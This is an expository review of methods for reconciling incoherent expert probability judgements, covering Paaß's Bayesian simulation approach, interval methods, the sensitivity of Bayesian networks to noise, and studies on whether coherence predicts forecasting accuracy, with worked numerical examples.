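The unknown is p, the list of probabilities of all the worlds. Every other probability can be calculated by adding and dividing entries of p, so probabilities that come from the same p are coherent with each other.

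For each judgement, q is again the stated probability, and π is now the value that p implies for the same quantity. The measurement distribution, P(q given p), is the analyst's opinion of how likely the expert would be to state q if p were correct. The judgement can also be much vaguer than a number. If the expert is asked only whether A has a probability of at least 0.8, the analyst needs the chance that the expert says yes when the probability is that high and the chance that they say yes when it isn't.

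If the errors in the judgements are independent, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(p given all the answers) ∝ P(p) × P(q₁ given p) × P(q₂ given p) × …

P(p) is the prior, which describes the analyst's beliefs about p before hearing any answers. The result is a second-order distribution that assigns a plausibility to every coherent p. Conflicting answers no longer stop the calculation, because each one only makes some choices of p less plausible than others. The calculation can still fail if the analyst assumes that certain errors are impossible, so Paaß suggests giving every answer at least a small probability under every p.

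### Turning a margin into imagined cases

The analyst still needs a noise level for each answer. Paaß asks how close the answer probably is, and then treats it as if the expert had counted n cases. If the answer is within m of the correct value 90% of the time, then approximately:

n = q(1 − q) × (1.645 / m)²

The 1.645 is there because 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre. An answer of 0.7 that is correct to within 0.1 is worth about 57 imagined cases, and one that is correct to within 0.2 is worth only about 14. The measurement distribution is then binomial:

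P(q given p) ∝ π^(nq) × (1 − π)^(n(1 − q))

The formula multiplies the two factors because it gives the chance of seeing nq cases in which the event happened and n(1 − q) in which it did not. With 57 cases, the answer 0.7 is about 0.3 times as likely if π is 0.6 as if π is 0.7, and about 0.01 times as likely if π is 0.5. With 14 cases, these figures rise to about 0.7 and 0.3, so the answer is much weaker evidence against other values of π.

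The conversion depends heavily on what the expert means by a margin. In *Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities*, a study from 1989, Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull (2013) collected nearly 1,000 probabilities from three paediatric cardiologists, who gave each one as a range. For example, they expected 30% to 40% of babies with a certain heart defect to make a grunting sound. Nobody had told them how sure they should be that the true figure lay inside the range. The researchers assumed odds of about 2 to 1 that it did, or one standard error each way, which makes the range equivalent to 0.35 × 0.65 / 0.05² = 91 cases. If the doctors had meant a 90% range, it would have been equivalent to 246.

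Imagined cases are convenient because an analyst can add real ones to them. The 91 imagined cases include 32 with grunting. In the following year, 7 of 19 babies with the defect grunted, so the estimate became 39 out of 110, or 0.355, almost the same as before. The approach fails when experts give every possible answer to a question a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. Those judgements count as infinitely many cases, so no amount of data could change them. If at least some of the answers have less extreme ranges, real cases can still raise a probability of zero. Zeros need correcting, because 74 of the 3,210 events that the cardiologists gave a probability of zero did occur. Spiegelhalter and colleagues proposed treating every zero as a range of 0% to 4%.

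### Searching by simulation

With four worlds, an analyst could examine the possible values of p directly. With 40 propositions there are more than a trillion worlds. Paaß therefore represents p by a sample of worlds. If 64 worlds in a sample of 200 are wet-wet, that sample gives rain on both days a probability of 0.32. A procedure called the Metropolis algorithm then wanders through the possible samples:

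1. Start with any sample.
2. Make a small change, such as switching one proposition from true to false in a few of the worlds.
3. Calculate how likely the experts' answers would be under the old sample and under the new one.
4. Move to the new sample with probability min(1, new likelihood / old likelihood), and otherwise keep the old one.
5. Record the probabilities of interest and go back to step 2.

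The rule in step 4 takes the smaller of the two numbers because a probability can't be more than 1. The rule always accepts a change that makes the answers more likely, and sometimes accepts one that makes them less likely.

The forecaster's answers are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2, each with a 90% margin of 0.1. A current sample with 64 wet-wet worlds and 16 wet-dry ones would fit the first two answers exactly but imply 0.32 for the third. If the proposed change turns eight wet-wet worlds into wet-dry ones, the implied values become 0.40, 0.70 and 0.28, which fit the second answer worse and the third better. The answers are then 0.75 times as likely overall as before, so the algorithm accepts the change with probability 0.75.

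After many rounds, the share of time the algorithm spends in any region matches that region's posterior probability. For the three rain answers, the best-fitting values are about 0.36, 0.78 and 0.28, close to the least-squares result. The 90% range for rain on both days is roughly 0.21 to 0.34.

If the answers conflict badly, the algorithm can take a long time to find samples that fit them reasonably well. Paaß speeds up the search by first treating each answer as if it rested on far fewer imagined cases, then gradually raising those numbers to their proper level.

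### What one more judgement can do

Paaß tried the method on four propositions, two "symptoms" A and B and two "outcomes" C and D, linked by rules that form a loop. He assumed that independent experts had supplied the probabilities, with 90% margins of 0.1 or 0.2. He ran the simulation twice, each time with a sample of 200 worlds. The second run added a judgement that the probability of A given B is 0.7, correct to within 0.1.

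| Probability | Median before (10th to 90th percentile) | Median after (10th to 90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| D, given B | 0.781 (0.589 to 0.906) | 0.765 (0.550 to 0.845) |
| D, given not-B | 0.486 (0.259 to 0.629) | 0.330 (0.183 to 0.498) |
| D, given neither A nor B | 0.347 (0.098 to 0.593) | 0.120 (0.019 to 0.339) |

Although the extra judgement doesn't mention D, it cuts the median probability of D given neither symptom to about a third of its earlier value. A system that treated its inputs as exact would have reported a single number in each case, without showing that one more judgement could change it this much.

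The table is puzzling, though. Adding up its medians for the separate worlds puts the probability of A given B at about 0.77 before the new judgement and 0.81 after it, which is further from 0.7. Meanwhile, the probability of not-A given not-B rises from about 0.33 to 0.69. The new judgement may really have been 0.7 for not-A given not-B, which would also explain why the first row hardly changes.

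When someone has to act on one case now, the mean of the second-order distribution is usually all they need. Spiegelhalter and colleagues cite a proof that a network should process a single case using the mean of each uncertain probability, and that the imprecision affects how fast the network learns from later cases. The imprecision also matters when someone is deciding whether to collect more information or whether to trust the model at all. In those decisions, as Paaß warns, people who see only point estimates may take risks because they don't know how variable the estimates are.

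The simulation also helps to identify the answer that conflicts most with the others. The analyst compares each stated probability with its average in the posterior and looks for the largest gap relative to the margin. When Paaß added another judgement, that B has a probability of 0.3 given not-A, the 0.7 was the most contradictory input. In the rain example the gaps are about 0.04, 0.02 and 0.08, so the analyst should check the 0.2 for both days first. The largest gap doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, because if several experts share a mistake, the one who avoids it will stand out.

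### The prior and shared errors

Experts usually answer questions about one, two or three propositions at a time. Paaß points out that the prior alone then determines how larger groups of propositions interact. He calls the choice of prior an important issue that needs more study, and the rain example shows why. Nobody asked the forecaster for the chance of rain on day 2 if day 1 is dry. If the prior treats every distribution over the four worlds as equally plausible, that probability is left unconstrained, with a 90% range from 0.05 to 0.95.

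Paaß used a different prior, which comes from how the program changes its samples. The program switches a proposition in randomly chosen worlds, regardless of what else is true in them. This in effect assumes that the two days are nearly unrelated, even though each probability taken alone, including each conditional one, has a uniform prior. Random switching tends to spread wet second days evenly over the worlds with wet and dry first days. Once the forecaster's answers have pushed the chance of rain after a wet day to about 0.78, the program will therefore put the chance after a dry day close to that as well. A larger sample strengthens the assumption, although the sample size is supposed to affect only the accuracy of the approximation.

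Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that no two answers share an error. Suppose an expert gives 0.7 with a margin of 0.1, then gives the same answer when the analyst repeats the question later. The formula counts 114 cases and narrows the margin to 0.07, even if the expert has only remembered the first answer. Paaß acknowledges that answers based on common information will be correlated, but assumes independence because it makes the formula much simpler. That assumption fits his imaginary experts, who were independent of each other, but not the answers one engineer gives to 40 questions about the same plant.

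Computing time was a concern in 1990 but is less of one now. In a larger test with 40 propositions and more than 400 uncertain judgements, the simulation stabilised after two minutes on an IBM mainframe. Paaß reports no comparison with a known answer, however, so the test doesn't show whether the result was accurate. Rare events are harder to handle because a proposition with a probability of 0.02 holds in only about four worlds out of 200, which makes any probability conditional on it very unstable. Paaß suggests giving the worlds unequal weights, so that half of the sample can represent the rare case.

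### Intervals instead of distributions

Other systems of the period gave each probability a lower and an upper limit. This method needs no measurement distribution or prior, but conflicting intervals may have no solution. If the forecaster's three answers are each correct to within 0.05, the first two imply a probability of at least 0.35 × 0.75 = 0.26 for rain on both days, while the third allows at most 0.25. Widening the margin to 0.1 makes the answers compatible, with a probability of rain on both days between 0.21 and 0.30, but the method doesn't show which values in that range are more plausible.

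Intervals also widen quickly in long calculations because they allow for all the errors going in the same direction. Suppose a process has ten steps, each with a success probability of 0.9 give or take 0.05. The limits for the whole process are 0.20 and 0.60. If the 0.05 is a 90% margin and the errors are independent, the 90% range is only about 0.29 to 0.42. Paaß counts this narrower range as an advantage of measurement distributions, which it is if the errors are independent. If the same optimism affects all ten judgements, the wide interval describes the uncertainty better.

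Nau (1999), in *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities*, discusses the same problem for groups of experts. Keeping only the probabilities that every expert allows may leave none, while keeping those that any expert allows gives a range that can only widen as more experts join. Nau instead lets each expert state several intervals and say what fraction of a fixed betting stake they would risk on each. In one example, one expert puts a probability at no more than 0.4 and another puts it at no less than 0.5. Neither risks a full stake on that limit, so their opinions can still be combined, but the conflict guarantees an opponent a profit of 5% of the total stake.

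### Do noisy inputs change the conclusions?

Carrying uncertain and conflicting probabilities through a model may be unnecessary if noise in them barely changes the model's answer. Researchers have tested this on Bayesian networks, in which arrows show which variables directly influence others and each variable has a table of conditional probabilities. In *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996) added noise to the probabilities in networks for diagnosing liver and bile disease. Even large amounts of noise reduced diagnostic performance only modestly.

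In *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (2013, first published in 1996), Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues describe the design and try to explain the result. They used three networks with 42, 146 and 245 variables and added normally distributed errors to the base-10 log-odds, with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3. An error of 1 multiplies or divides the odds by ten, which turns a probability of 0.8 into 0.98 or 0.29. They added errors separately to three kinds of probability: how often a disease causes a finding, how often the finding appears without any of the listed diseases, and how common each disease is. Errors in the first kind did the most damage, mainly by making the networks less confident about diseases that were present.

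Noise had little effect partly because so much evidence supported the correct diagnosis. With a full set of test results and no added noise, the networks gave it an average probability of 0.978. Henrion and colleagues conclude that including the right diseases, findings and links in a network matters more than having precise numbers.

Another part of the explanation is that Henrion and colleagues measured performance by the average probability given to the correct diagnosis. Suppose a disease is present in 70% of similar cases. System A always gives it a probability of 0.7, while system B gives it a probability of 1 in a random half of cases and 0.4 in the rest. Both score 0.58 on this measure because B's errors average out. Henrion and colleagues present this as a reason why symmetric noise doesn't matter. But B is certain in half of its cases and wrong in 30% of those, which could matter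 a great deal to the patients. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21 for A and 0.30 for B.

Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, also criticise the average. They argue that comparisons based on log-odds noise may be valid only while the noise is small enough that the disturbed values form a single peak. In the medical experiments even the lowest noise level was too high for that, and many of the disturbed probabilities were near 0 or 1. They propose checking whether the most probable causes keep their order. Their preliminary results for three networks that diagnose aircraft system faults showed that some were more sensitive than researchers had believed.

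None of these experiments tested errors that all go in one direction, though people's judgements often contain them. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients, and each of two independent findings appears in 90% of people with it and 2% of people without it. A patient with both findings has the disease with probability 0.95. If an expert's answers about the findings are pulled towards 0.5 as in the noise model, with d = 0.1, the 90% becomes 82% and the 2% becomes 11.6%. The calculated probability of disease falls to about 0.34. Adding more findings wouldn't cancel the error, because the strength of each would be understated in the same way. Henrion and colleagues list systematic biases as something still to test, and they expect networks that predict the future to be more sensitive than networks that diagnose.

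### Noise terms in current methods

Statisticians now elicit opinions mostly to obtain prior distributions for data analysis. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues reviewed this field in *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) and found that the dominant approach is still to fit a convenient distribution to the expert's answers, usually by least squares, without modelling how the errors arose. The alternative, which they trace to Lindley and colleagues, models the noise in the answers and uses Bayes' theorem to infer the expert's opinion.

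Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution*, estimate the noise instead of asking for a margin. The expert gives probabilities for ranges of something observable, such as people's heights, and the program looks for the statistical model whose predictions come closest. A number α measures how tightly the answers cluster around those predictions:

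α ≈ (n − 1) / (2 × KL)

Here n is the number of ranges and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Suppose the expert assigns four ranges probabilities of 0.10, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, and the best model predicts 0.15, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.15. Then KL is about 0.025 and α is about 60, which is roughly the noise level of Paaß's 57 imagined cases. A low α may mean that the expert is imprecise or that no model of the chosen type fits what they believe, and the analyst can't tell which from α alone. The noise distribution also requires the expert's answers to sum to 1, so the analyst has to deal with subadditivity first.

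Pitcan (2026), in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*, asks how noisy an expert's plausibility ratings can be before an analyst should ignore them. The expert gives typical values of a quantity and rates how plausible each one is. In the cases studied, the ratings improve the estimate only if their relative error is below about 60%. Above that, the analyst does better to use the values alone. Pitcan's first version of the model made each rating's error proportional to the plausibility itself. It therefore treated ratings of almost impossible values as nearly free of error, which led to the absurd advice to ask experts about those values. Adding a minimum error to every rating fixed the problem.

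Some recent methods don't ask experts for numbers. In *Preferential Normalizing Flows* (2024), the expert picks the most likely of several options, and a random term allows for inconsistent choices. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2025) reconstructs complicated beliefs from choices between two options. The experts in that study were simulated, and the method needs hundreds to thousands of choices, which few real experts would be willing to make.

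*Causal Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg, 2026) may describe the modern method most similar to Paaß's, though it estimates a diagram of causes instead of a distribution over worlds. The expert says whether one variable directly causes another, the reverse, or neither, and two parameters set how reliable those answers are. The program keeps a collection of candidate diagrams, gives more weight to those that fit the answers, and varies them using the same acceptance rule as Paaß's method, the minimum of 1 and a ratio. It also chooses the next question by how informative the answer is likely to be. Like Paaß, Bonilla and colleagues treat the errors in different answers as independent, but they report that their method remained competitive in tests where the expert departed from the assumed model in several realistic ways.

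An expert's assumed reliability has a large effect on the results of such methods. *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025) used simulated experts to answer questions about causal links, and the answers of more reliable experts changed the result more. The researchers could set reliability at 90% because the experts were simulated. An analyst working with a real engineer has to estimate reliability from past answers or the engineer's own margins of error, or guess.

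## Does greater coherence mean greater accuracy?

An analyst often has no record of an expert's past forecasts, but can check within minutes whether the expert's answers are coherent. This check would be more useful if coherence also gave some indication of accuracy. People who think it does may be making either of two claims. The first is that adjusting a person's forecasts to make them coherent improves them, which a theorem supports within limits. The second is that coherent people forecast better than incoherent ones, which researchers can test only by comparing people.

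### Moving to the nearest coherent set

In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students to estimate the chances of simple and complex weather events. No student's estimates were coherent, but an optimisation procedure found coherent probabilities close to them. In *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, Osherson and Vardi (2006) considered the harder case of a panel whose members judge different but overlapping events. The panel's combined estimates will probably be incoherent, so the task is to find the coherent set of probabilities that best represents the group.

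Later studies call this approach the coherent approximation principle. It replaces the stated probabilities p with the coherent probabilities y that lie closest to them, meaning those that minimise the distance:

ι = √[Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)²]

This is the same calculation as least-squares reconciliation with equal errors, but the argument from accuracy doesn't require the expert to have any underlying probabilities. The distance ι also measures how incoherent the original answers were.

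For the expert who gave A a probability of 0.6 and not-A 0.3, the nearest coherent pair is 0.65 and 0.35. The table shows the sum of the Brier scores for the two forecasts.

| | Stated: 0.60 and 0.30 | Adjusted: 0.65 and 0.35 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A occurs | 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.250 | 0.1225 + 0.1225 = 0.245 | 0.005 |
| A does not occur | 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.850 | 0.4225 + 0.4225 = 0.845 | 0.005 |

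The adjusted forecasts score better by 0.005 whatever happens, and nobody had to know anything about A to make the improvement.

Geometry explains why the adjustment improves the score whichever outcome occurs. The pair of forecasts can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the probability of A on the horizontal axis and the probability of not-A on the vertical axis. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between them. The summed Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome that occurs. The shortest path from the stated forecast, (0.6, 0.3), to the line meets it at a right angle at the adjusted forecast, (0.65, 0.35). By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the stated forecast to either outcome equals the squared distance from the adjusted forecast to that outcome plus the squared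 distance between the two forecasts. The adjustment therefore lowers the score by 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005 in both cases.

The gain can be larger when more outcomes are possible. In an example from Predd and colleagues, one event is given a probability of 0.95, and a second event, which must occur whenever the first does, is given only 0.55. The nearest coherent forecast gives 0.75 to both.

| | Stated: 0.95 and 0.55 | Adjusted: 0.75 and 0.75 | Gain |
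|---|---|---|---|
| Both events occur | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Only the wider event occurs | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
| Neither occurs | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.08 |

The squared distance moved is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, which is the smallest possible gain. The coherent forecasts here fill a triangle whose corners are the three outcomes, and the adjusted forecast sits on one edge. The path to it meets that edge at a right angle, so the gain is exactly 0.08 if either outcome at the ends of the edge occurs. The path makes a wider angle with the direction to the third outcome, so the gain is larger if that one occurs. In general, the coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of the possible outcomes, so they form a region without dents. This means the angle is never less than a right angle, and the gain is never less than the squared distance moved.

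### When the guarantee holds

De Finetti proved that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a better Brier score in every possible case. Predd and colleagues extend this result to any continuous, proper scoring rule that adds together the scores for separate events. A rule is proper if people expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe. Under these rules, no other forecast scores at least as well as a coherent one in every possible case.

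Absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, shows why the scoring rule has to be proper. Someone who believes that A has a probability of 0.6 expects an absolute error of 0.48 if they state 0.6, but only 0.47 if they state 0.65, so they do better by exaggerating. The guarantee also fails for this measure. Moving forecasts of 0.6 for A and 0.3 for not-A to 0.65 and 0.35 leaves the total absolute error unchanged. If an expert gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 to three mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility, adding 0.033 to each makes them coherent but raises the total absolute error by 0.033 whichever outcome occurs.

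The best adjustment also depends on which proper scoring rule the analyst uses. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under that rule, the coherent pair nearest to 0.6 and 0.3 is 0.652 and 0.348, which is also the result of averaging the two answers in log-odds. Switching to this pair improves the score by 0.011 whatever happens.

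*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that similar results hold under much weaker conditions than requiring the total score to be a sum of separate scores. The results can fail if the scoring rule is not continuous. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2011), in *Coherent conditional probabilities and proper scoring rules*, cite an example of a discontinuous proper rule and an incoherent forecast that other incoherent forecasts beat but no coherent forecast does. The scoring rules forecasters commonly use are continuous, so this is mostly a theoretical concern.

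### Why the gain can be tiny

For an event and its complement, making the forecasts coherent is guaranteed to lower the summed Brier score by the square of the distance they move, so the gain falls quickly as the inconsistency shrinks. Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.38 need to move by only 0.01 each, which lowers the score by 0.0002. Knowledge of the subject matters far more. If event A does not occur, adjusting forecasts of 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.65 and 0.35 lowers the score from 0.850 to 0.845. A better-informed expert who gave 0.4 and 0.5, which are just as incoherent, would score 0.41 without any adjustment.

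The guarantee also applies only to the total score, so a decision maker who cares only about A has no guarantee of a better forecast. If A does not occur, raising its probability from 0.6 to 0.65 worsens the score for A from 0.36 to 0.4225. The total still improves because the score for not-A improves by slightly more.

Not every repair is guaranteed to reduce the penalty. The analyst could make the answers coherent by leaving 0.6 alone and raising 0.3 to 0.4, but the penalty would then rise from 0.25 to 0.32 if A occurs.

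### What changes with conditional probabilities

A forecast for day 2 that is conditional on day 1 being wet can't be right or wrong if day 1 is dry. Gilio and Sanfilippo therefore score a conditional forecast only if its condition occurs, and count zero otherwise. They prove that the link with coherence still holds for every bounded, continuous proper rule. If a set of conditional forecasts is incoherent, some other set never scores worse and sometimes scores better. As *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) explains, this definition of coherence is equivalent to the betting definition, so the forecasts that another set beats in this way are the same ones that expose a person to a sure loss.

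However, the better coherent set may not be the nearest one. The table compares the rain forecaster's probabilities (for rain on day 1, on day 2 if day 1 is wet, and on both days) with the least-squares adjustment and another coherent set.

| Weather | Stated: 0.4, 0.8, 0.2 | Least squares: 0.347, 0.776, 0.269 | Another coherent set: 0.36, 0.72, 0.259 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both days wet | 1.040 | 1.011 | 1.037 |
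| Only day 1 wet | 1.040 | 1.101 | 0.995 |
| Day 1 dry | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.197 |

Least squares does worse than the stated answers if only day 1 is wet. The product rule makes the set of coherent forecasts curved, so the argument about right angles no longer works. The ordinary distance also counts a change to the conditional forecast in full, although nobody scores that forecast when day 1 is dry. The forecasts in the last column do better than the stated answers in every case, but an analyst has to search for them.

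Least squares can still be a reasonable choice here. If the probabilities it produces are right, it does worse only about 8% of the time and lowers the average penalty by roughly 0.008. But the analyst can no longer guarantee an improvement for every outcome.

### Are coherent people better forecasters?

The theorem compares a forecast with an adjusted version of itself, so it doesn't show that more coherent people are more accurate than less coherent ones. Someone who knows nothing and answers 50% to every question about an event and its complement is coherent. After working through scenarios, Tetlock's foxes became less coherent than his hedgehogs, although the foxes were the better forecasters.

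For a long time, experiments usually found that coherence and accuracy were unrelated. In a study that George Wright and others published in 1994, 35 university students forecast the quarter-finals, semi-finals and final of the 1989 World Snooker Championship. Wright and colleagues later reported that the study found no relationship between how incoherent people were and how badly calibrated they were. Their 1988 study had reached a similar result. They concluded that making someone more coherent would not necessarily make them better calibrated. Poor calibration can have other causes, such as faulty memory or looking only for evidence that confirms a first guess.

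Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, consider that conclusion premature and object to both the sample size and the measures. A study of 35 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value is about 0.46 or more, and detecting a correlation of 0.3 with the same probability would take about 85 people. The accuracy score squared each error, so errors in opposite directions added up, but the coherence score averaged the errors, so they cancelled. A student whose related answers summed to too much on one question and too little on the next could therefore look coherent, which would hide any link between coherence and accuracy.

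Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, re-examined the snooker study, measuring accuracy by the number of correct predictions. Accuracy correlated with three kinds of coherence at 0.22, 0.39 and 0.39. This is consistent with the report of no relationship between coherence and calibration, because someone who picks most of the winners may still be far too confident.

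Two of the three correlations are hard to interpret, though, because Zhu and colleagues used the same judgements to measure both coherence and accuracy. When they simulated people who answered at random, those two measures still gave average correlations of 0.19 and 0.24. The best evidence in the study comes from the third measure, and it favours a link. Random answers produced no correlation on that measure, while the real students' answers produced one of 0.39.

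Whether 35 students were too few depends on how strong a link one expects. When people were simulated as reasoning according to the Bayesian sampler, the correlations were between 0.42 and 0.55, which a study of that size would usually detect. In a 2016 survey, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer asked 125 economists about the risks of prostate cancer and found a correlation of −0.06, where the same model predicted only 0.09. According to the simulation, that survey had about a one in five chance of finding a significant link. Because the simulation assumes that a link exists, it shows only that the economists' result is compatible with one.

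### The poker study

Zhu and colleagues then ran a study designed to avoid these problems. They asked people how often various combinations would appear in 1,000 deals of three cards. One set of questions asked about three cards of the same suit, exactly two of the same suit, and three different suits, for which the correct answers are about 52, 551 and 398. The study used three such sets about cards and three equivalent sets about coloured balls in an urn. For each set, they measured incoherence as the difference between 1 and the sum of the three estimated probabilities, and inaccuracy as the total absolute error.

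The participants were 45 people who had never played poker, 37 who had some experience and 186 from an online forum for serious players. The forum members were more accurate and more coherent than the other two groups, who did not differ from each other.

The researchers compared each person's coherence on one set with their accuracy on another, to avoid measuring both on the same answers. Six sets give 30 comparisons for each group. The correlation was significantly positive in 25 of them for the novices, 16 for the occasional players and 27 for the forum members. It was never significantly negative.

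Other measures of coherence correlated less strongly with accuracy. One counted how often people rated a narrow category as more frequent than a wider one that contained it. Its average correlation was 0.14 for novices, 0.18 for occasional players and 0.24 for forum members, and only the last was clearly different from zero.

Knowledge of poker doesn't seem to explain the link between coherence and accuracy. The link appeared among the novices, and controlling for recent play hardly changed it. People also did equally well with cards and with balls, even the 32 who thought the two tasks were different. Zhu and colleagues suggest that some people have more mental capacity or try harder, and that this improves both. The study didn't measure either explanation directly, so this is a guess. Card probabilities have exact answers, and the link could easily be weaker for forecasts of wars and elections,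 where people start with different information.

### How a prior can trade coherence for accuracy

A method of judging can make someone's probability judgements more accurate and less coherent at the same time. Zhu and colleagues argued in 2020 that the Bayesian sampler's pull towards 0.5 can have this effect.

Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must occur, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Someone recalls four cases and estimates each outcome's probability as x/4, where x is the number of cases that fit it. The three estimates always sum to 1, but with only four cases, their squared errors sum to 0.165 on average. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure for each outcome changes each estimate to (x + 1)/6. This roughly halves the average total error, to 0.083, but the three estimates now always sum to 7/6, or about 1.17.

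This is consistent with the theorem, because a coherent set of estimates is even more accurate. Subtracting 0.056 from each estimate makes them sum to 1 and lowers the average total error to 0.074. Starting from a probability of one third for each outcome, instead of one half, gives the same result, but the person has to know that there are three outcomes. Someone asked about only one outcome may not have thought about how many alternatives there are, in which case one half is a convenient starting point.

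The correction can make experts less accurate when they judge rare events such as disasters. For an event with an underlying probability of 0.02, four recalled cases and the same correction give an average squared error of 0.028, compared with 0.005 for the simple proportion.

So the correction makes each person's judgements less coherent, but coherence and accuracy can still be correlated across people. Those who bring more cases to mind have less random error and need less correction. Zhu and colleagues simulated the poker study by assuming that some people think of one case and others of ten. With the same correction, the probabilities given to three outcomes add up to 1.33 on average with one case and 1.08 with ten. The simulation reproduced the positive correlations in all three groups, although they point out that other models might do so too.

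### A test of coherence

A dedicated test can also measure coherence separately from accuracy. In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) developed the Coherence Forecasting Scale, a questionnaire that tests how well people understand and apply rules of probability, such as those for complements and joint events.

In three forecasting tournaments that rewarded accuracy, one of them on a public online platform, people who scored higher on the scale made more accurate forecasts. Their scores also explained more of the differences in accuracy than any other personal or demographic measure in the study. These results are better evidence than the snooker study provides, because the test questions were separate from the forecasts. The scale may still predict accuracy only weakly, though, and because it also tests whether people know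 the rules, high scores may partly reflect comfort with numbers.

Collins and colleagues cite evidence that superforecasters, who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a large tournament on world politics, also do better than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.85 between consistency and accuracy among nine AI forecasting agents. However, FutureSearch builds such agents, and its measure of consistency included common-sense plausibility as well as logic.

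### Giving coherent judges more weight

If coherent judges tend to be more accurate, a group's forecast might improve when they count for more. The group's forecast is then a weighted average:

group forecast = Σ(ωⱼ × yⱼ) / Σωⱼ

Here yⱼ is judge j's forecast after it has been adjusted to the nearest coherent set, and ωⱼ is a weight that falls as the judge's incoherence ι rises. Coherence weighting needs only two or more logically related judgements from each person, whereas most methods of weighting experts require a record of past forecasts or an extra test.

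In one research task, people estimate the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon (A), that Buzz Aldrin was (B), and that either man was (A or B). The probabilities of A and B should sum to the probability of "A or B". Suppose three judges answer as follows.

| Judge | Stated: A, B, A or B | Incoherence ι | Adjusted: A, B, A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9, 0.1, 1.0 | 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 1.0 |
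| Second | 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.8 |
| Third | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 |

Collins and colleagues compare three formulas from earlier studies. Each has a number β that the analyst chooses, and a higher β favours coherent judges more strongly.

| Method | Weight | Weights with β = 1 | Group forecast for A, β = 1 | Group forecast for A, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
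| Exponential | e^(−βι) | 1, 0.84, 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Relative to the worst judge | [(max ι − ι) / max ι]^β | 1, 0.50, 0 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Rank | (1 / rank)^β | 1, 0.50, 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

The exponential formula bases a judge's weight only on that judge's own incoherence. The formula that compares each judge with the least coherent one always gives the least coherent judge no weight, even if that person is only slightly less coherent than the rest. The rank formula gives the second most coherent judge the same weight whether they are close to the first or far behind. With β = 10, both of these formulas give nearly all the weight to the most coherent judge.

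*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) shows that the order of adjusting judgements for coherence and averaging them makes no difference if the measure of distance used in the adjustment matches the type of average, but can matter otherwise. Suppose one person gives an event and its complement probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.2. With least squares and a simple average, the group's probability for the event is 0.75 in either order. If the analyst instead makes each pair coherent by dividing by its total, adjusting first gives 0.742 and averaging first gives 0.75. The difference is small here, but an analyst should at least choose the order before seeing the results.

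### Results of coherence weighting

Coherence weighting was developed partly because ordinary averaging needs every expert to be coherent and to answer every question. In *Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2008) proposed a method that requires neither. According to Collins and colleagues, coherence weighting improved the accuracy of group forecasts about sports and the economy in that study.

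In the largest test, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, combined nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. Weighting people by measures of their likely credibility made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than coherent adjustment alone did. However, all the forecasts concerned one election, so surprising results in a few states could affect the accuracy of thousands of them at once.

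Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked for extra related judgements and used them to adjust each person's answers and decide how much weight to give them. This improved accuracy by up to 30% compared with a simple average. The method also handles people who answer 0.5 when they mean "I don't know". Their answers look coherent if the analyst asks only about a statement and its negation, because 0.5 and 0.5 sum to 1. Adding a question about "A or B", where A and B are mutually exclusive, reveals the problem. Someone who gives 0.5 to both A and B should give 1 to "A or B", but these people answer 0.5 again.

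Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019) tested both forecasts and events of known probability in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*. Adjusting the answers to make them coherent improved accuracy every time. Coherence weighting could improve it further, but the gain depended on the weighting formula and on how they asked the questions. This difference is expected, since only adjustment comes with a mathematical guarantee.

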